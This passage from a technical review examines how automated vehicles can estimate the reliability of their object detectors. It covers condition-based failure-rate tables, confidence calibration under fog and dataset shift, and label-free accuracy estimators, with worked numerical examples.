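The 5% depends on how common fog is as well as on the weather recogniser. Suppose the recogniser misses one foggy frame in five and never mistakes clear weather for fog. If 10% of frames are foggy, fog makes up 2.2% of the frames judged clear, and the failure rate across all frames judged clear is 2.8%. In a month when 40% of frames are foggy, fog's share rises to 11.8% and the failure rate to 6.5%, even though the recogniser and the table have not changed.

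Engineers can allow for recognition errors by sorting the test images by the recogniser's own output instead of by human labels. The stored failure rate for "judged clear" then includes foggy images that the recogniser mistook for clear ones, but only in the proportion found in the test set. Engineers can also weight the stored failure rates by the recogniser's probabilities. If it gives a 70% chance of clear weather and 30% of fog, the weighted failure rate is 13.4%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate.

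Misjudged conditions can also corrupt the table if the system keeps updating it. Herd and colleagues divide each new observation among the possible conditions according to their probability, so a failure in a scene that is 80% likely to be clear and 20% likely to be foggy adds 0.8 failures to the clear count and 0.2 to the foggy count. This requires a separate way to detect that a failure occurred. They also simulated errors by moving clear-day observations into rarer conditions, and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between conditions without making the figures look more precise than they are.

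The paper's formulas suggest that looked-up results are less reliable for the rarest conditions. With the two imaginary observations included, the estimated recall in fog at dawn or dusk is 25%. If 1% of the clear-day observations, about 42 people, were wrongly assigned to that condition, the estimate would rise to about 51%. It would be less accurate but appear more certain, because the paper's measure of uncertainty depends only on the number of observations and would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

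### Failure records for places

A car can recognise its location more easily than the density of fog. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) therefore stored detection results by place. Their car drove the same route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months and recorded about 70,000 images. Many errors had a fixed local cause. The detector kept reporting one bike rack as a pedestrian, and the camera tended to overexpose images at the exits of covered sections.

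If $k$ of $n$ past results at a place were correct, the record describes the detector's success rate $\theta$ there with a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. This curve over the possible values of $\theta$ narrows as results accumulate. The software treats perception as failing if $\theta$ is below a chosen level, and then compares the expected losses from driving and from asking a human to take over.

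For example, with five correct results out of seven and a level of 0.6, the probability that perception is failing is 32%. If driving wrongly is as bad as handing over needlessly, the car should drive, because 0.32 is less than 0.68. If driving wrongly is three times as bad, the human should take over, because the weighted probability of failure is 0.95, which is more than 0.68.

Labelling 70,000 images by hand was impractical, so a lidar-based pedestrian detector provided the reference answers. The car needed lidar only to build the records. However, the lidar detector's errors are recorded as camera errors.

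The researchers compared two kinds of record. One pooled all past drives at a location. The other used only past images that resembled the live one closely enough for the navigation system to match them, so a night drive would draw mainly on earlier night drives. With equal costs and the 0.6 level, the appearance-matched version gave these results for an older detector and for MS-CNN, a neural network:

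| | Older detector | MS-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection error, whole route | 43% | 51% |
| Frames on which the car chose to drive | 41% | 33% |
| Share of those frames with a detection error | 30% | 43% |

The records helped modestly. With MS-CNN, the car did not drive on two thirds of the frames, and 43% of the frames on which it did drive still contained an error. Errors were defined strictly, as even one false or missed pedestrian detection anywhere in the image.

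The decisions were also unstable. In one setting with MS-CNN, the car reversed its decision every metre on average. A human driver can need up to 15 seconds to resume control, according to research that Gurău and colleagues cite, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres in that time. Records based on location alone have one advantage here, because a planner can consult them before the trip and avoid a bad stretch.

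### Measuring damage without naming the weather

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) do not use named conditions. They attach a small network to the detector's internal features and train it on artificially degraded photographs. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which is its position in an abstract space. Training moves two different photographs closer together if they have the same combination of blur, noise and other damage, and farther apart if the damage differs. An image's position then reflects how damaged it is more than what it shows. The researchers call this arrangement a degradation manifold.

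The average position of clean images serves as the reference $\mu$. For a new image $x$ with position $z(x)$, the degradation score is the cosine distance

$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

The system raises a warning when the score passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold on clean images to achieve a chosen false alarm rate, so they don't need labelled failures. A different camera may require a new threshold.

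The tests used several detectors and kinds of damage that differed from those in training. At the highest severity, images clustered by kind of damage, although training used no labels for it. Becker and colleagues report strong separation of clean from degraded images, including on other datasets and in natural weather.

However, these tests measured how well degradation was detected, and the researchers state that they do not aim to predict whether individual detections are correct. Degradation can be nearly harmless, as heavy simulated rain was for one detector in the drone tests. Engineers could measure the failure rate at each distance from the reference and store it in the table. They would have to check that equal distances mean equal risk of failure, which is not true of simpler measures of image damage, such as contrast. At the strongest setting, simulated smoke and dust reduced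 contrast to almost the same level, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that a YOLOv11 detector's recall was 39% in smoke and 6% in dust.

### Fixed thresholds and measurable severity

A stored failure rate applies only to one detector at one operating point. In AegisBench, the benchmark behind those drone tests, Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept each detector's threshold fixed for all 28 conditions on a dataset. Choosing a new threshold for each condition would have been unrealistic, because a drone in flight has no labelled images to retune with. However, a fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure, since the detector may still detect people with scores below the threshold. They therefore reported mAP alongside recall, and it confirmed the collapse in low light. Engineers have to measure the failure rates again after any change to the model or its threshold.

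The vehicle should be able to measure how severe a condition is. AegisBench defines its three levels of low light as exposure losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops. At the strongest level, the camera receives about 1/22 of the original light, as at dim dusk. The strongest smoke lets through about a quarter of the light from the scene. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not fit these levels to real incidents, but a reader can at least compare them with a measured light level or visibility.

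Other benchmarks number their levels from 1 to 5 without a common unit. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows that two standard tools produce different amounts of "Gaussian blur" at the same level. It proposes measuring how far each level changes the image. This makes benchmarks easier to compare, but the measurement requires the undamaged original image, which a car driving in fog does not have.

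Errors are possible even with physical units. AegisBench scales motion blur to the size of the image, so the strongest blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people in both datasets fall into the same size band in pixels, so blur at the same level covers far more of a person in the first dataset than in the second.

### Combined conditions and synthetic weather

Conditions occur in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Six kinds of weather, three levels of daylight, four speed ranges, three states of the lens and five distance ranges make 1,080 cells. Showing at 95% confidence that a cell's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, or about 323,000 for all the cells. Ordinary driving will not spread cases evenly across the cells. As Kläs noted in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*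 (2018), the cases with the largest effect on accuracy can be rare in a representative sample and hard to collect. A decision tree needs fewer cases because it merges cells, but merging can hide a rare and dangerous combination in a large leaf of mostly safe cases.

Simulation can supply the missing combinations. Groß and colleagues added nine kinds of damage to real images of traffic signs, including rain, darkness and a steamed-up lens. They drew the combinations from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations, so the effects occurred together about as often as they would on the road.

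It is still unclear how well such images represent real weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a large robustness study, concludes that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real changes in conditions. But it used real adverse conditions only to test segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. It tested object detectors only on synthetic corruptions.

A lookup table also needs accurate failure rates, while a benchmark only needs to rank detectors correctly. Suppose three detectors fail on 10%, 20% and 30% of images in synthetic fog, and on 30%, 45% and 60% in real fog. The synthetic test ranks them correctly, which is enough for choosing a detector, but a table built from it would understate every failure rate in real fog by at least half.

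A modest number of real images can expose such an error. If the synthetic entry for fog is 10% and the detector fails on 12 of 40 independent real cases, the lower 95% bound on the true failure rate is about 18%, so the entry is too low. Forty cases are too few for a precise replacement, but the upper bound, about 44%, can serve as the entry until more data arrive.

The drone tests suggest that detectors need this kind of check in darkness. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors further on the milder levels of simulated low light. Recall at the strongest simulated level, which they had left out of training, rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19. The improvement did not carry over to real night images.

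## Does a calibrated confidence score stay calibrated after deployment?

A failure rate looked up by weather is the same for every image taken in that weather. A confidence score comes with each output, so it could in principle separate good outputs from bad ones in the same weather. Engineers first have to check the scores against labelled data, and usually have to correct them. The correction works well on images like those used to fit it. It helps much less when conditions change, and in some tests it left the scores worse calibrated than they were without it.

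### Measuring calibration

A classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, is calibrated if a share $p$ of its outputs with confidence $p$ are correct. Of 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps. With $n_m$ of the $N$ outputs in bin $m$, the formula is

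$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

For example, a classifier might produce these 100 outputs:

| Outputs in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Its ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

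Overconfidence of this kind is common in neural networks, and long training makes it worse. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained a network on small photographs for 200 passes through the data. Its calibration error was lowest around pass 60, then grew while accuracy improved only slightly.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

The usual corrections leave the network alone and adjust its scores afterwards, using labelled images held out from training. Temperature scaling, the dominant method according to Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, adjusts them with a single number $T$. Before the softmax, the network gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by $T$:

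$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label never changes.

The software chooses $T$ by minimising the average of $-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$ over the held-out images, where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability given to the right class. Suppose every image produces the three logits above, and the right class is always the first or the second. If the first class is right 65% of the time, the average is 0.84 at $T=1$ and 0.76 at $T=2$, so the higher temperature fits better. If the first class is right 90% of the time, the average is 0.34 at $T=1$ and 0.51 at $T=2$, so the original scores fit better.

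Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve. It sorts the held-out outputs by score and calculates the share that are correct at each level. Wherever a higher score has a lower share, it merges the two levels. Suppose there are ten outputs at each of the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, of which 2, 6, 4 and 8 are correct. The two middle shares, 0.6 and 0.4, are in the wrong order, so they merge into 0.5, and the corrected scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Because the method is so flexible, it needs a lot of data. Even the merged level, with 20 outputs, has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

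### Calibrating boxes

An object detector outputs boxes, so its calibration measures compare confidence with precision instead of accuracy. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which replaces each bin's accuracy in the ECE formula with its precision. The full version also groups boxes by position and size. Position matters because calibration can be considerably worse near the edges of the image, as *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) found.

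D-ECE treats every box that passes the IoU requirement as equally good. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore defined a localisation-aware error, LaECE. It compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes, and averages the result over the $K$ classes:

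$$\text{LaECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j^c}{N^c}\,\Big|\text{conf}_j^c-\text{precision}_j^c\times\overline{\text{IoU}}{}_j^c\Big|$$

If a bin contains ten pedestrian boxes with an average confidence of 0.80, and eight of them match a pedestrian with an average IoU of 0.70, then precision is 0.80. The D-ECE gap is therefore zero, but the LaECE gap is 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24.

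In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) proposed a variant, LaECE₀, that also gives credit for partial overlap. They argue that a badly placed box still carries information for the software that receives it. If one of the two remaining boxes overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of 0.40 and the other touches nothing, the average IoU of all ten boxes is 0.60 and the gap is 0.20.

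Calibrating scores on one of these measures can make them worse on another. On COCO, Kuzucu and colleagues used Platt scaling, which is like temperature scaling but also adds a shift. Fitting it for D-ECE cut that error from 12.8 to 0.9 points but raised LaECE from 13.2 to 16.3. Designers have to decide whether a score of 0.8 should mean "probably an object" or "a box in the right place".

The IoU requirement is also stricter for small objects. A box shifted two pixels sideways on a person six pixels wide has an IoU of 0.5, while the same error on a person 60 pixels wide gives 0.94. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, therefore calibrates against a distance measure that does not depend on size.

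All these errors also depend on which boxes are counted. Adding 90 background boxes with a gap of 0.01 to the ten pedestrian boxes lowers the weighted gap from 0.24 to 0.033, although the pedestrian scores are no better. A minimum score threshold excludes such boxes, but a fixed threshold favours some detectors over others. In one comparison of five detectors, the one with the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 had the best at 0.70.

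### Objects without a box

Suppose the ten boxes above came from images with 20 pedestrians. The detector would have missed 12 of them, but D-ECE, LaECE and LaECE₀ wouldn't change because they are calculated only from the boxes. In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, Co-DETR was the best calibrated of 14 detectors after isotonic regression, yet it still missed 22.7% of the objects at its operating point.

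*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) recommends also checking the probabilities that a detector gives to "background", so that the check includes some of the objects the detector missed. It still excludes objects for which the network never proposed a candidate box. Adapting a detector's final stage to new conditions has the same limit, as Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença noted in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026).

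Recalibration can cause misses by lowering a real object's score below the operating threshold. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold for each class after recalibrating. They use the LRP error, which combines misses, false positives and poor box placement into a figure from 0 (perfect) to 100. When they took the thresholds and the temperature from a different dataset, the LRP error on COCO rose from 57.3 to 61.5.

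### Calibration and ranking

A failure detector needs scores that separate wrong outputs from right ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that a model that returns the same overall class frequencies for every input can be perfectly calibrated.

Similarly, in the earlier example of 200 failures in 10,000 images, a failure detector could report a 2% risk of failure for every image. It would be perfectly calibrated on that test set but useless for raising an alarm, because any threshold would flag either every image or none.

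A second monitor might report 40% in fog and 1.2% elsewhere, which are the true rates. It is as well calibrated as the constant monitor, but its output also distinguishes high-risk conditions from low-risk ones. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and separation, is 0.0196 for the constant monitor and 0.0167 for the second (lower is better). Conversely, a monitor that gave every correct output a score of 0.60 and every wrong one 0.59 would separate the two perfectly but be badly calibrated.

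Temperature and Platt scaling keep a detector's boxes in the same order by score if the same correction applies to every box. Each threshold on the new scores then matches a threshold on the old ones that produces the same alarms and the same mistakes. Isotonic regression can give the same score to boxes that had different scores, but it can't reverse their order. Calibration still helps engineers choose a threshold, since they can weigh a 20% risk against the consequences of braking, but it can't make an uninformative score separate correct boxes from wrong ones. A correction can change the order if it uses other evidence, such as the box's class or position.

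### How calibration fails when images change

A change in the mix of conditions alone can make a calibrated score miscalibrated, just as it can change an average failure rate. For example, outputs with a confidence of 0.8 might be correct 95% of the time by day and 65% at night. A test with equal numbers of day and night outputs would show no calibration error, but in a car driven only at night, confidence would exceed accuracy by 15 percentage points.

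The gaps can be larger on new kinds of images. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues calibrated image classifiers only on clean images, then tested them under 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the ECE in percentage points. The median is for a typical corruption, and a quarter of the corruptions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

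| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Dropout here means running the same network several times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks. Temperature scaling helped on both datasets, but it left gaps of 18 points or more under the harsher corruptions of CIFAR-10. On a third dataset, of advertisement clicks, calibration under shift was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

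Results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to real shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with mostly natural shifts, combining five ways of training with ten corrections. The test data included mammograms from scanners absent from the training data and tissue slides from other hospitals. Ensembles again improved calibration under shift, as did starting from a large pretrained model. Methods designed for shifted data were not consistently better than simple ones.

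### Detectors in fog and in another city

Kuzucu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the detector Deformable DETR. They fitted the regression on ordinary images from either COCO or Cityscapes, a German-led dataset of street scenes, and tested it on both ordinary and altered images.

| Test images | LaECE₀ before | LaECE₀ after | LRP error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 7.7 | 57.2 |
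| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 10.7 | 71.5 |
| Similar objects from another dataset | 16.4 | 17.2 | 72.0 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.0 | 56.8 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.5 |
| Cityscapes, simulated fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.5 |

Recalibration roughly halved the calibration error, which then rose by only one point in fog, while the LRP error rose by almost 13 points. The confidence scores were still about as well calibrated for the remaining boxes, but the detector performed much worse. Missed objects raise the LRP error but cannot raise the calibration error, so a vehicle maker could find calibration satisfactory in fog and overlook a serious loss of detection.

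In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied two 3D object detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar, on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation images and tested them on the other 60%, then under ten kinds of sensor corruption at three severities. In a separate experiment, they trained and calibrated the camera detector on Boston data and tested it on Singapore data.

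Their own method lowers confidence for unfamiliar objects. Inside these detectors, a list of 256 numbers represents each candidate object. A density model learns which lists are common among correct detections in the training data. At run time, the temperature for a candidate becomes

$$T' = T\,\big(1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the candidate's density relative to the calibration images, in standard deviations, $s$ is a fitted constant, and $\gamma$ limits the size of the correction. The method applies the same idea to Platt scaling and isotonic regression. With $T=1$ and an assumed $\gamma$ of 0.5, a box score of 0.88 can fall no lower than 0.79, however strange the object looks. If only half of such boxes are correct, the score is still far too high.

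For the camera detector, the D-ECE in percentage points was as follows, with a separate correction for each class:

| | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Under corruption, isotonic regression reduces the error from 13.0 to 12.0 when one correction serves all classes, and to 7.4 when each class has its own. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the standard corrections end up close to the uncalibrated detector under corruption, which is true here only of the single correction. For the lidar detector, isotonic regression reduced the error from 22.5 to 15.7 with one correction and to 7.1 with separate ones. Under corruption, splitting by class helped far more than adding density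 to the class-wise corrections. Density made a clearer difference in the move to Singapore, where it removed almost 30% of the remaining error.

Density can also change the order of the boxes, so in principle it could improve failure detection. On ordinary images it hardly did, with mAP rising from 38.26 to 38.36 for the camera detector and falling from 54.53 to 54.36 for the lidar detector.

### What each remedy requires

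Calibrating on changed images works if they differ from the training images in the same way as those the system meets in operation. Calibrating on the wrong images can make the scores less reliable. Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression fitted on COCO cut the D-ECE of Deformable DETR on COCO from 12.8 to 1.3, but fitting it on Objects365, another dataset of everyday objects, raised the error to 14.2. A car could store a separate correction for fog, but it would need labelled foggy images and a reliable way to recognise fog. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to expect calibration data from several sources to cover the shifts a system will meet.

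A simpler method does not require predicting the shift. It adds photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, and treats each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under real shifts across the datasets tested, even for medical images that look nothing like the textures.

This is probably because the textures raise the fitted temperature, which makes every output less confident. If accuracy is 90% on ordinary images and 70% on changed ones, lowering confidence from 90% to 84% on both cuts the gap on changed images from 20 points to 14 but creates a 6-point gap on ordinary images. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on several datasets. In a car that drives mostly in ordinary conditions, confidence scores would be too low most of the time.

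Density-aware scaling needs access to the network's internal features. It also assumes that unfamiliar objects are more error-prone by an amount that engineers can learn from ordinary images, since both the density model and the strength of the correction are learned from them. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, an earlier density-based method greatly improved calibration on the mammograms, changed little on many datasets, and worsened calibration for some combinations on the tissue slides. Density models also add computing time. The one used by Beemelmanns and colleagues took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. A simpler one took 0.6 milliseconds, but it left the camera detector with a D-ECE of 7.43 under corruption, practically the same as isotonic regression without density.

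Ensembles can be built without knowing what shift is coming, but they need enough computing power to run several networks, and the networks must disagree enough when they are wrong. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. For classifiers, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each network without the textures, which often made ensembles worse, and then averaging the networks' outputs.

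The advice is hard to apply to detectors, because the software must first decide which boxes from different networks show the same object. When Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six networks, the D-ECE on ordinary images was 9.1, compared with 8.6 for a single uncorrected network, and mAP fell from 38.3 to 33.2. They attribute this to the merging step, which grouped neighbouring traffic cones and barriers into one object.

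Whichever remedy engineers choose, they need labels from the new conditions to check whether it worked. This check takes less work than a full recalibration. For example, if 272 of 400 independent boxes with scores near 0.80, taken from many drives, are correct, precision is 68%, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points, so the scores are clearly too high.

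## Can accuracy be estimated from images without labels?

Checking a calibrated score in new conditions took several hundred labelled boxes, and a car entering an unfamiliar city has none. Several methods estimate accuracy from a batch of unlabelled images. On familiar kinds of change, the best estimates are within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds, they can be wrong by 20 points or more, and there is no way to tell from the images which case applies. The methods also need so many images that a single car would often get the estimate too late.

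### Three estimates from confidence scores

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence over the batch. The two match if the scores are calibrated, but on new kinds of images the estimate is usually too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the difference of confidences (DoC). It starts from the accuracy $A$ measured in a labelled test and subtracts the fall in average confidence $\bar c$:

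$$\hat A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{test}} - (\bar c_{\text{test}} - \bar c_{\text{new}})$$

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts scores instead of averaging them. On the labelled images, engineers choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of scores below it equals the error rate. The estimated accuracy on $m$ new images with scores $c_j$ is then the share at or above the threshold:

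$$\hat A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(c_j \ge t)$$

For example, a classifier gets eight of ten test images right and then meets ten new ones:

| | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Test images | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.62, 0.51 |
| New images | 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48 |

The test error is 20%, so two of the ten test scores must lie below the threshold. Any value between 0.62 and 0.75 works, such as 0.70. Four of the new scores are below 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives 74%. It was 3.6 points too high on the test images, so DoC subtracts that excess and estimates 71%.

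ATC uses its threshold to estimate the total number of errors, but does not identify individual errors. The two lowest-scoring test images may not be the two that the classifier got wrong.

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 networks trained on ImageNet on natural shifts such as sketches, artworks and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points. Using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy gave an error of 9.2 points, and using the difference of confidences (DoC) as the estimate of the fall in accuracy gave 7.2. Fitting a line on artificially corrupted images to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence reduced the error to 5.0.

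The same study shows that results on artificial corruptions may not hold for natural shifts. A measure of how far the new images' features had moved from those of the old images matched DoC on unseen corruptions, with an error of 3.9 points for each, but did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts. DoC was also less accurate than average confidence under two kinds of blur, and it was off by 39 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected to make classifiers fail.

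Garg and colleagues compared the methods on more datasets. These are the average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the original data:

| Test images | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Non-living objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
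| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

ATC is best in every row, but its error doubles when the classes contain subtypes absent from the training data. A comparable case on the road would be a classifier that learned "vehicle" from cars and vans and then has to classify rickshaws.

Using one threshold or temperature for all classes can also give wrong accuracy estimates. Suppose a classifier labels 900 images "car" with an average confidence of 0.92 and 100 images "truck" with an average confidence of 0.72, and 90% of each group are correct. The overall average confidence is 0.90, which matches the accuracy. In a batch with equal numbers of both labels, it falls to 0.82, although accuracy is still 90%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) fits separate corrections for each class and combines several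 confidence scores. The method reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, and it also estimates precision and recall.

### Why no estimator works everywhere

Garg and colleagues proved that estimating accuracy from unlabelled images has no general solution. Suppose engineers know everything about the labelled test data and exactly how often each possible image occurs in the new conditions. They can still determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible rule linking the new images to their labels. Any method that works for one kind of shift will therefore fail for some other kind.

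A small example shows how the same images can fit two accuracies. A classifier labels every tall roadside shape a pedestrian and every short one a bollard. In a labelled test of 100 shapes, 60 are tall and 40 short. A new, unlabelled batch has 84 tall shapes and 16 short ones. The table gives the test counts and two possible truths about the new batch:

| | Tall pedestrians | Short pedestrians | Tall bollards | Short bollards | Correct |
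|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled test | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80 |
| New batch, if height predicts the label as before | 63 | 2 | 21 | 14 | 77 |
| New batch, if only the share of pedestrians changed | 81 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 88 |

In the middle row, a tall shape is still a pedestrian 75% of the time. This is covariate shift, the narrower definition of distribution shift that Ferreira and colleagues use. In the bottom row, 90% of pedestrians and 30% of bollards are still tall, but pedestrians have become more common. This is label shift. The classifier receives identical images in both cases and returns identical scores. If those scores were calibrated in the test, at 0.75 for tall shapes and 0.875 for short ones, average confidence and DoC both estimate accuracy at 77%. That estimate is correct under covariate shift but 11 points too low under label shift.

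An engineer who knows which kind of shift has occurred can calculate the accuracy. Under covariate shift, each tall test shape counts 84/60 = 1.4 times and each short one 16/40 = 0.4 times, so the 45 and 35 correct answers become 63 and 14, a total of 77. Under label shift, the share of pedestrians $\pi$ must satisfy $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.84$, so $\pi$ is 90%. Pedestrians then count 1.8 times and bollards 0.2 times, which gives a total of 88 correct answers.

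Fog violates both assumptions. It changes what a pedestrian looks like, which rules out label shift, and it produces images unlike any in a clear-weather test, so the test images can't be reweighted to match them. If the new batch contained 84 tall bollards of a new design, at most 16 answers would be correct.

ATC also makes an assumption about how the data change. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that relies on two features, one that always indicates the label and one that usually does. ATC's estimate stays accurate when the second feature becomes less reliable, but it is too high when the strongest examples of the first feature disappear. Haze might have a similar effect by making every object fainter.

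*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing estimators for relying only on the model under test, whose outputs become biased under shift. It adds evidence from a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. The estimate then depends less on one model's mistakes, but the method also assumes that the foundation model works well in the new conditions.

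### From a label-free score to mAP

The share of predicted labels that are correct is not enough to evaluate an object detector, because it leaves out the objects the detector misses. Researchers therefore look for a score that can be computed without labels and that rises and falls with mAP. They make many altered copies of several labelled datasets and measure both mAP and the score on each copy. They then fit a straight line to these pairs and use it to estimate mAP on a new, unlabelled dataset from its score. For example, if copies with a score of 0.80 have an mAP of 20 and copies with a score of 0.90 have an mAP of 40, the estimated mAP for a new dataset with a score of 0.85 is 30.

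For their box stability score, Yang and colleagues run the detector with and without dropout and pair the boxes so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. With $N_i$ pairs in image $i$ and $M$ images, the score is essentially the average overlap:

$$\text{BoS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\text{IoU}\big(b_{ij},\, b'_{ij}\big)$$

(The paper's own formula averages a loss based on generalised IoU, which also accounts for the distance between boxes that do not touch. A loss falls as overlap rises, but the fitted line absorbs the change of sign.)

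If one box does not move under dropout and another, ten pixels wide, shifts one pixel sideways, the overlaps are 1 and 0.82, and the score is their average, 0.91. If a third box disappears under dropout, the score is still 0.91, because $N_i$ is the smaller of the two box counts.

The researchers drew 250 images from each of ten vehicle datasets, including COCO, BDD100K and KITTI. They made 50 altered copies of each 250-image sample, using random combinations of edits such as changes in brightness, sharpness and rotation. They fitted the line on the 450 copies from nine datasets and tested it on the unaltered tenth, repeating this for each dataset. For one detector, box stability had an average error of 2.25 mAP points, compared with 4.46 for ATC. In the pedestrian test, which used nine datasets, its error was 3.29, barely better than the 3.42 of an entropy-based score.

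The score has limits that matter in a car. It correlated only weakly with accuracy on individual images, and its error was low only for batches of more than about 50 images. Yang and colleagues also warn that the score may stop tracking mAP when mAP falls to 1 or 2%, because a detector that misses almost everything leaves too few boxes to compare.

### Prediction Consistency and Reliability

Yoo and colleagues avoid running the detector a second time. Their method, Prediction Consistency and Reliability (PCR), combines two scores and uses the candidate boxes that non-maximum suppression normally throws away.

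For the consistency score, the software draws the smallest rectangle around all the candidates that overlap a final box. It then averages two measures of agreement between the final box and this merged box. One is their IoU. The other is the closeness of their centres, calculated as one minus the distance between them divided by half the final box's diagonal. A final box of 40 by 30 pixels inside a merged box of 50 by 36 has an IoU of 0.67. If the centres are five pixels apart, the closeness is 1 − 5/25 = 0.80, so the box's consistency $s_i$ is 0.73. The score for an image with $N$ final boxes is

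$$S^{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\sigma_C(h_i)$$

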